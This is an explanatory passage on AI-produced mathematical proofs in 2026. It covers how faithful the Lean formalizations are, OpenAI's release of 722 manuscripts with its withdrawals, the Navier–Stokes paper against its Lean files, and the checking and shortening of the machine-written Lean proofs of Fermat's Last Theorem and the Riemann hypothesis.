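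He thought that the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly was that Axiom's system had proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning rules out a list that is too short, but not a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one family accidentally included every group, the claim that each finite simple group is on the list would be trivial.

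Authors can guard against this by proving simple facts about a new definition. For a definition of "prime", they might show that 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it, that 1 and 4 don't, and that every number above 1 has a prime factor. Joseph Myers said in the forum thread that some definitions would need more lemmas showing that they are correct as well as usable before they could go into Mathlib.

Someone auditing a statement can likewise test it on small cases. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs its model judges to substitute values that the informal problem might exclude, such as 0 for a positive integer, and check whether the formal statement still fits. An auditor can also look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once, because contradictory hypotheses imply anything. These checks don't help if the written problem is not what its author meant, as with problem 124,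 whose Lean statement matched one of Erdős's two published versions.

### Detecting unfaithful statements automatically

Reading statements is slow, and models now translate mathematics into Lean in bulk, so several teams have tried to automate checking them. *FaithformBench* (2026) divides bad translations of theorems into three kinds. A model can turn a true claim into a false one, turn a false claim into a true one by silently correcting it, or change a claim's meaning without changing whether it is true. Silent correction is harmful when someone uses Lean to look for errors in a paper, because the translation removes the error.

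Lean can reveal some of these faults. If the original theorem is true and a model finds a formal proof that the Lean version is false, the translation must be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) searches automatically for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses to find defects in collections of Lean problems, but reports that detecting many defects still requires someone who understands the mathematics.

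When a problem has a single numerical answer, another test is to check whether the Lean version accepts a second one. If it does, it isn't a faithful version of the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the natural number x for which x − 5 = 0, and the Lean version asks only for a natural number satisfying `x - 5 = 0`. Lean accepts 5, but it also accepts 3, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative.

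*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to machine-translated competition problems. Its provers found a provable answer for 46% of the statements and two different provable answers for 5.4%. Two judge models independently called 187 (83%) of the roughly 225 flagged statements unfaithful and 17 faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers, both judges reclassified all 17 as unfaithful. That change is weak evidence, because the question revealed that something was wrong, but the test is valid without the judges as long as each problem has only one answer. The test can't detect an unfaithful statement if its only provable answer is wrong or if the provers find no proof.

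Many teams instead ask a language model whether the two statements match. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), a Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged faithful, and scored only 3 of them below the threshold. The expert could see the models' scores, which may have influenced the result. The review left out translations the models had rejected, so it doesn't show how many of those were faithful. Some teams also have Lean prove that two translations are equivalent, a check that *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses to compare accepted translations. Equivalence rules out accidental differences between the two, but both may contain the same mistake.

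*ProofPatch* (2026) compares a model judge with formal evidence on the same statements. The judge agreed with the existing labels on 84.5% of 1,487 statements. Showing it evidence from the kernel, such as a proof that a statement is false, didn't improve this figure, mainly because the judge had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements that the kernel showed to be false or to have contradictory hypotheses. Of the seven it missed, five were labeled unfaithful. The other two were labeled faithful, but both are versions of a textbook exercise in number theory that are false at n = 0.

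The judge was much less reliable on harder mathematics. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but according to the labels only 40 of those were, and someone had to read and dismiss the other 38 objections. The kernel evidence flagged only eight statements, seven of them correctly. For advanced statements, a formal refutation is therefore strong evidence of a mistake but is seldom available.

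## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Reading one research paper can take months. An unreleased model had produced most of the mathematics in the manuscripts. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

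According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9.3% of them led to published results. But many of the 372 results are partial. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer broke down the 372 by percentage in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The approximate numbers below are calculated from their percentages.

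| | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

A certificate establishes that the formal statement is true, but as of October 10 Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 216 or so problems, readers had to rely mainly on the prose. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to check because a reader can test the example without following how the model found it.

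Outsiders can see little of how the model worked, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A typical result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000.

### A sign error and three withdrawals

On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three was about Weil classes, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture.

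A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof, as a constructed example shows. Mathematicians often prove that an object exists by computing a number and showing that it isn't zero. Suppose the computation gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, but the middle term should have been negative. The correct result is then 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the proof doesn't show that the object exists, though it still may.

An error like this is hard to find by checking citations and definitions, because all of them can be correct. Someone has to recompute the term, or formalize the argument so that the kernel rejects it. Rereading a paper that relies on the result won't reveal the error, because that paper may contain no mistake of its own.

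By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed one. If each repair affected one manuscript, OpenAI had corrected or withdrawn 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, in four days. The true share with errors is almost certainly higher, because hardly anyone had read the papers closely by then. Nie and colleagues' grader found repairable mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints, so many of the October manuscripts probably contain some too.

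Asking a chatbot is not a quick way to get a better estimate. The mathematician Melissa Lee tried it for Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Lee does not mention any specific error identified in its response. The training data of a model trained on older papers contains many bogus solutions to famous problems and few real ones, so the verdict may well have depended more on the claim than on the argument.

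### Hilbert's tenth problem and the results beneath it

Some papers that were not withdrawn also built on others in the release. One of the most important results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Trying whole numbers one after another will eventually find a solution if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends, so it can't show that there is none. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm works for every equation.

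The corresponding question about fractions stayed open. The two questions differ because an equation such as 2x = 1 can have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. One way to prove that no algorithm exists for fractions would be to find equations that pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. Adding those equations to any other equation would restrict its unknowns to whole numbers, so an algorithm for fractions would also solve the whole-number problem, which no algorithm can do. But nobody could find suitable equations. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions does not use them.

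That proof depends on two other new results from OpenAI's collection. One is about the rational points on certain elliptic curves, a family that includes y² = x³ − 2. The other is about modularity, the kind of link between equations and highly symmetric functions that Wiles established in order to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both results as unconfirmed, so an expert who accepted all 62 pages would still have had to check two more papers.

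If a reader is 95% sure of each of the two supporting results, and 95% sure that the main argument works if they are true, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%, assuming the chances are independent. With ten such chances, it would be about 60%. The chances may not be independent, because one model produced all these papers. If the model tends to make the same mistake in several papers, the chance that all three are right is somewhat higher than 86%, though it can't exceed 95%.

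A Lean file must state any unproved supporting theorem as a hypothesis or an axiom, but a prose paper can rely on one with just a citation. Relying on a supporting result is much less risky when that result has its own certificate. For example, four other papers in the release cite its most celebrated theorem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

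The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's middle line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that their real parts never exceed some fixed number below 1. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at the edge of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower farther from the real axis.

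OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the middle line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to zeta and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

The position of the zeros limits how much the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted value. With the new theorem, the difference is at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴ this is 10²¹, or roughly 5% of the 1.8 × 10²² primes below x. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10¹², but many applications only need an error smaller than x by some fixed power, which earlier theorems could not provide. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann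 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the "vast majority" of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version.

The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of zeta, so it is easy to audit. The part about zeta can be written in one line:

```
∀ s : ℂ, 7 / 8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

This line includes s = 1, which is harmless because Lean's junk value for zeta there isn't 0. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI also replicated the check of the proof.

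Number theorists had little doubt that the theorem was correct, so they could concentrate on how the proof works. Less than two weeks after the release, Quanta Magazine described the proof as unlike other recent AI proofs, because human experts had worked through its argument. They had expected any proof to need a new concept, but this one combined ideas they already knew. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who with Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain when certain multiples are removed. But according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

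The Lean file shows none of this, since it doesn't distinguish a new idea from an old one or record who had it first. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, published a digest of the release's number theory two days after it appeared. Leech and colleagues quote him calling the theorem "a very strong intermediate result", one that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. His remark explains why the theorem surprised specialists so much, although a proof of the full hypothesis superseded it in November. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who contributed short comments to the Proofs and Prompts blog post *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

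### First impressions of the other papers

Most of the early reactions came from people who had read the list of results and perhaps skimmed a paper or two, so there are few detailed accounts of the writing. Henry Wilton, who cares about at least 13 of the problems, had taken only "a cursory glance" at their solutions when he wrote that they "vary wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting them all to take months. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory in the section on that field, which left its specialists with unusually many important papers to read at once.

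One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to a favourite problem. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee does not identify the paper or quote an unclear passage, so her account doesn't explain his reaction.

The most specific complaints come from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item needs a colour, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one item's colour forces the colours of all the items linked to it. But the conjecture is that, with enough colours, no efficient method can tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles where hardly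 any can, assuming that P and NP are different.

OpenAI's release contains a proof with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz read the proof on the first evening and sent her impressions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her description of the proof as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

Some of Moshkovitz's objections are about the paper's organization. Proofs in this area typically store an answer in an error-correcting code, so that a test that reads only a few positions is likely to expose a bad answer. The reader needs to know that the test usually passes a correct encoding (completeness) and that anything that often passes resembles a correct encoding (soundness). A human author would normally put these claims in one lemma. Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's Astra model for them, and it combined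 statements from all over the paper.

She also found many citations irrelevant or confusing. The paper drew on earlier work without explaining why it could do so "despite impossibility results", which are theorems showing that certain methods can't succeed under certain conditions. A specialist who knows such a theorem will look for the point where a new proof gets around it. The certificate implies that this proof does, but doesn't help a reader find where or why, which may be the most useful thing to learn from the proof.

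The paper's main new object is a code that Moshkovitz called "completely new" and "bizarre", with a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists normally use. Unlike the coined terms in the amateur proofs, the code can be replaced by its definition to leave a complete argument, but a reader lacks a reason to define it that way. Moshkovitz thought a proof might exist using a more natural code. She wrote all this after one evening with the paper, and further study could make the construction seem less strange.

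Experts can also recognize ideas that other readers find obscure. Roman Sauer wrote to Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks appears in the solutions of two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat at small scales, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper, and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions. He called those solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. A specialist who reads that the solution to problem 207 uses Sauer's trick knows where to start and can learn the trick from a better source than the manuscript.

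### Two weeks with the multiplication algorithm

*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) is the fullest account by an expert reader. David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney, and Joris van der Hoeven devised the previous record method for multiplying very large whole numbers, and OpenAI's algorithm builds directly on it. Harvey believes very few people understand every detail of the older method.

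Fast multiplication treats the digits of a number as a signal. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) gives the example of 1234 × 5678. Multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other takes 16 multiplications. Adding the products that belong to the same decimal place gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. A fast Fourier transform instead converts each number's digits into a new list. Multiplying the two new lists entry by entry and reversing the transform gives the same seven sums. This method saves no work overall for four-digit numbers, but it saves a great deal for numbers with millions of digits.

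Harvey's note places the new result in a long history. In the table, n is the number of binary digits, and each entry shows how the number of steps grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

| Year | Upper bound on the number of steps |
| --- | --- |
| 1971 | n log n · log log n |
| 2007 | n log n · K^(log* n) |
| 2021 | n log n |
| 2026 | n (log n)^(1−ε) |

In the 2007 bound, K is a constant and log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. That number is at most 5 for any n that could arise in practice.

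Harvey and most other specialists had believed that n log n was the best possible. He pointed out that most of the remarkable theorems in the release were at least expected to be true, and "This one was not." In the first version of OpenAI's paper, ε is 2⁻¹⁸², and many commentators made fun of such a tiny improvement. Harvey considers it enormous because of how it grows. If log n is 2ᵏ, then log log n is k, while (log n)^ε is 2^(εk). However small ε is, the exponential eventually overtakes k, so the new gain becomes far larger than all the gains since 1971 combined. With ε = 2⁻¹⁸², that happens only when k is about 10⁵⁷, for numbers too large for any computer to store.

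Harvey tried to read the papers and soon gave up. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the main one. He did not understand the explanations at first, and kept asking narrower questions. After two weeks of what he calls very hard work, he understood only a small fraction of the paper. The model seemed to absorb all of it in minutes and correctly answered his questions about fiddly technical details. Harvey therefore wondered whether the exposition was at fault or was just written for a different kind of reader.

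He concluded that the result was plausible and "possibly correct", but stressed that he had not checked it in serious detail. He reasoned partly that thousands of language models had presumably read the paper, so somebody would have reported an error by then. This is fairly weak evidence, because models tend to miss the same mistakes, as the tests on First Proof solutions showed. His own judgement that the bound has the right form should count for more, since he knows the older algorithm thoroughly and understood some of the new steps.

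When Harvey wrote on October 20, he knew of no Lean proof of the bound. He said that one would greatly increase his confidence if an expert had checked its definitions and main statement. OpenAI published a related Lean proof on November 24. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that this proof shows the Fourier transform of n values needs about n times the square root of log n operations, and that one outsider has already rebuilt and rechecked it. But the proof doesn't verify the multiplication algorithm, because each operation in its theorem forms a weighted sum of two values, with any constants as weights, while Harvey's problem counts operations on single bits, where even writing down a constant takes work.

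Other experts have begun to write the explanations that the release lacked. On October 27 Amir Shpilka published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which explains OpenAI's method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps and gives an explicit version of the algorithm. The best earlier methods needed about n^2.37 steps. In November OpenAI added a 111-page proof that 9/4 is the best possible exponent, with a partial Lean proof, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

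### Whether anyone should have wanted these proofs

Most of the October results, like the multiplication algorithm, have no known practical use. Aaronson knows of no direct application for any of them, but argues that anyone who keeps raising this point misunderstands how mathematics progresses. He expects that if the relevant specialists understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, they could do many new things with them, some of which would be practical. He sees this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, at least for people who don't want to leave the use of the ideas to machines as well.

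Aaronson's argument is convincing for the theorems that people are studying. Number theorists needed about two weeks to work through the quasi-Riemann proof, and Shpilka's exposition appeared within three weeks. But these are among the most famous results of the release, and they attracted the best-prepared readers. A correct proof on a less prominent subject could remain unread for years, and it would lack most of the value he describes until someone read it.

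The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson disagrees. He argues that anyone may solve a mathematical problem, even a corporation that people hate, and that nobody has explained how leaving the problems unsolved would benefit the public. He also thinks a ban on such work would be impossible to enforce once everyone with a subscription can use similar models.

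Wilton's criticism is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone owning the problems. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians developed over decades or centuries, which gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A release of this size removes many of these problems before the community has had time to prepare. Wilton also objects that OpenAI released the papers without naming authors or submitting them to journals, and that it withheld basic information about how it chose the problems and how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 partly answers this last complaint, since it implies a failure rate of about 91%, but it doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

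The two positions are largely compatible. Aaronson defends anyone's right to solve the problems, while many of Wilton's objections are to how OpenAI published the solutions. Aaronson too wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. In November, Calegari wrote on his blog Persiflage (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026) that he keeps telling students that "understanding is the goal" and that mathematics is not a race to prove something first "by button pressing".

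OpenAI changed its practice within three weeks. Before announcing three more results on October 26, it gave the work to experts it calls "shepherds", according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. One result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Another concerns the Kakeya conjecture, a question in geometry. A reader who gets stuck on a step in one of these proofs can at least ask a person who has agreed to work through it.

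## Computer-checked proofs too long to read: Navier–Stokes, Fermat and Riemann

An expert who has agreed to answer questions can help readers through a hundred-page paper, but two Lean proofs released in the autumn of 2026 are each more than ten million lines long. Anthropic released a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works there, released one of the Riemann hypothesis in November. At ten seconds a line, reading the Riemann proof would take more than 20 years of full-time work. A third proof, about the motion of fluids, comes with a paper of only 166 pages, but specialists have struggled with the paper too.

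### Navier–Stokes: a paper and a Lean proof that differ

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Such a flow can develop one, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presented a written proof and a Lean proof on September 8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another model took 17 more hours to formalize it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

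Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published the general strategy. They built flows out of infinitely many layers, each free of singularities, that combine to produce a singularity. Their flows needed an outside force on the fluid, and adding up the layers made that force too rough for the prize problem, which requires a smooth one. OpenAI's proof gets a singularity from a smooth force.

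The details are much harder to follow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean files and found different arguments in some places, so Lean's check doesn't make it safe for a reader to skip the difficult parts. They first illustrate the danger by giving a chatbot a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. When they asked for this argument in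 Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepts the new proof, which confirms the theorem but doesn't make the original proof correct.

The mismatch in OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 is milder. The lemma is about solving an equation for a function φ, given a function F on a torus, a surface like the skin of a doughnut. F is a sum of waves, and solving the equation can enlarge the wave of frequency k by a factor of about |k|. The paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound m derivatives of φ.

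The calculation behind this is short. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives limit the size of each wave in F to about 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation multiplies this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of these bounds over all frequencies is finite, so φ has the bounds that the paper claims. The Lean version needs bounds on m + 5 derivatives of F, which leaves 1/|k|⁴.

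The paper's estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. The calculation shows that the paper's estimate is correct, but the certificate doesn't establish it. The two versions of another estimate, for the effect of pressure, are harder to compare. The Lean version contains a quantity missing from the paper's and has a substantially different proof, and neither bound clearly implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, since the certificate supports only the final theorem. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result should take it from the Lean files or check its written proof.

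They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. The theorem is about all possible texts, so a person can still compare one paper with its Lean proof, as they did.

Since then, some of the clearest explanations have come from work on related theorems. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable paper by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which proves that a fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity with no outside force. The second was a paper by Alpöge and Buckmaster, which proves the same for fluids with viscosity. In that proof, a computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous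 argument then turns it into an exact one. Tao found this strategy broadly clear but thought the paper still needed a professional write-up. Since zero counts as a smooth force, the theorem also answers the prize question, by a route that specialists had expected.

Making such proofs readable takes work. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received from Alpöge, during their earlier work on fluids, "the most horrendous I have ever read".

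### Fermat: 13 million lines for a theorem people understand

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. Hales lists the theorem among the major results that now have formal proofs, along with the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which he proved.

Hardly anyone needs to read these 13 million lines to learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Wiles's proof, including a supplement he wrote with Richard Taylor, is about 130 journal pages long, and number theorists have been teaching and extending it for three decades. It is this short partly because it cites earlier papers, whereas a Lean proof has to include every result it needs that isn't in Mathlib. The certificate makes an established theorem more certain, and readers who get lost in the Lean files can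 turn to Wiles's paper, but there was no such paper for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

On November 20 Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, an average of 99 lines per file. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and practically no comments. But two short files contain everything the archive claims to prove, so the statement was much easier to check than the proof.

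The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. They answered the four questions recommended on Kevin Buzzard's blog for any Lean project.

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the formal statement | A theorem that isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Compile the archive | Missing or broken files | Dozens of people succeeded and got the same exported proof |
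| Compare the statements | A changed definition of zeta or another term | Two programs found an exact match |
| Recheck the exported proof | Invalid steps, or a fault in one kernel | Several independent kernels accepted it |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run most of these checks by the evening of the first day. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, but on his machines the independent kernel nanoda checked it in 28 minutes, and con-leche, one of the kernels with its own correctness proof, took just over three. He also confirmed that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

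A few checks stopped early without finding an error in the proof. The checker lean4lean accepted all but five files at first. It hit its step limit on those five, which contained long computations, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but the current version of con-leche supported it.

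Lean's official kernel had accepted every compiled file by the first evening. But according to Maier, it was still checking the full exported proof on the morning of November 22, and Buzzard was waiting for the complete Comparator run. Four other kernels had accepted the export by then, so the delay gave little reason to doubt the proof.

Other volunteers combined the proof with an existing Lean project to derive Robin's inequality, the statement that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is Euler's constant. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Deriving it from the new theorem gives further evidence that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, because a trivial statement would not have helped prove the inequality.

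The community's certificate covered only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's archive proves four more theorems, which extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked all five. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports compiling the original archive on the university's servers, inspecting the axioms, and having Lean's kernel recheck every file. Nanoda then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other items that the five results depend on. He also explains why each formal statement expresses the intended hypothesis. Some mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about many more functions, and these proofs do not cover that claim.

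### Why machine-written Lean grows so long

Alpöge wrote in his note that a prose version, which he had decided not to publish, was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Maier, this figure surprised Thomas Bloom more than the claim itself did. Three days later Alpöge admitted on X that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the true figure was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge explained that he had seen no hope of producing anything readable and had aimed for length instead. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he wrote.

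Lean accepts a long proof as readily as a short one. People who maintain a shared library have reasons to merge similar lemmas, since they will have to read and repair them later. An agent whose only task is to get a theorem past the kernel can instead prove a small fact again whenever it needs it. Here is a constructed example:

```
theorem step_17 (a b : ℝ) (h : a ≤ b) : a + 1 ≤ b + 1 := by linarith
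theorem step_902 (x y : ℝ) (h : x ≤ y) : x + 1 ≤ y + 1 := by linarith
```

The two theorems differ only in the names of their variables, and Mathlib already has a more general version in which any number can replace 1. If later proofs use both, a program that deletes unused code will keep both. Single proofs can also be needlessly long. The one-word tactic `ring` proves that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², but a model that doesn't use it might write out every rearrangement.

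Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the archive. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the results in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds the tools for it, including many well-established theories that Mathlib lacks.

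These missing theories explain only part of the length. The final argument alone has about 1.1 million lines (6.6% of 17.4 million). Five days after the announcement, Anthropic released a complete proof, including background theories, that is about 15 times shorter than that. Most of the original length must therefore have come from repetition, long-winded proofs and mathematical detours, although we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

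### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, produced the short version with colleagues and Claude, which wrote all the Lean code. They released it on November 25 in two editions, one as short as possible and the other with a clearer structure and notes to guide readers.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 17.4 million | 175,187 |
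| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 792 |

The line counts for the new editions leave out comments and blank lines. Including them, the compact edition has about 113,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib.

Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but Jay gives his outline of it. Sernau replaced terms with their definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then reorganized the result into lemmas and definitions. In a made-up example, one file defines d(n) as n + n and proves several lemmas about it. Another defines e(n) as d(n) + d(n) and uses the lemmas to prove that e(n) is divisible by 4. With both definitions written out, e(n) = n + n + n + n = 4n, so the lemmas are unnecessary.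 Someone who tidied each file separately would probably miss this.

Other parts needed new mathematics. Sernau's team found an argument that avoided everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about numbers built from roots of unity. By the time Sernau's version came out, a developer outside Anthropic had used GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan to write 35,000 lines of another shorter proof, which the developer estimated was 70% finished.

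A rewritten proof must be checked again, because a shortcut could introduce an error or change the theorem. Rubinstein checked the compact edition within a day. Comparator confirmed that it proves the same five statements, and six kernels accepted it in a run of about five hours. Rubinstein's cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of readable mathematics, assuming that the original was 250,000 pages long in prose. The real figure is 60,000, which gives about 310 pages by the same calculation. Neither number is a good prediction, because prose can leave out routine steps but also has to explain the purpose of the important ones.

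### How much of the idea people can follow

The last stage of the proof is fairly easy to explain. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof uses sums like

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs from 1 to y. The terms after the sum cancel its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes depart from their average behaviour. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) is never much larger than √y. A zero of zeta with real part 0.6 would instead add a wave whose height grows like y^0.6. At y = 10²⁰, √y is 10¹⁰ and y^0.6 is 10¹², a hundred times as large.

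Such a wave pushes G up as well as down, so an upper limit on G is enough to exclude it. As *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* explains, the proof obtains an upper limit only slightly above √y for suitable combinations of such sums, on intervals from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. Further analysis then rules out every zero to the right of the critical line, and by symmetry there can't be any to the left either.

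Proving the upper limit is the hard part. The idea comes from a method Stepanov used for equations over finite number systems, where mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each solution of the equation. If it has degree 100 and vanishes five times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

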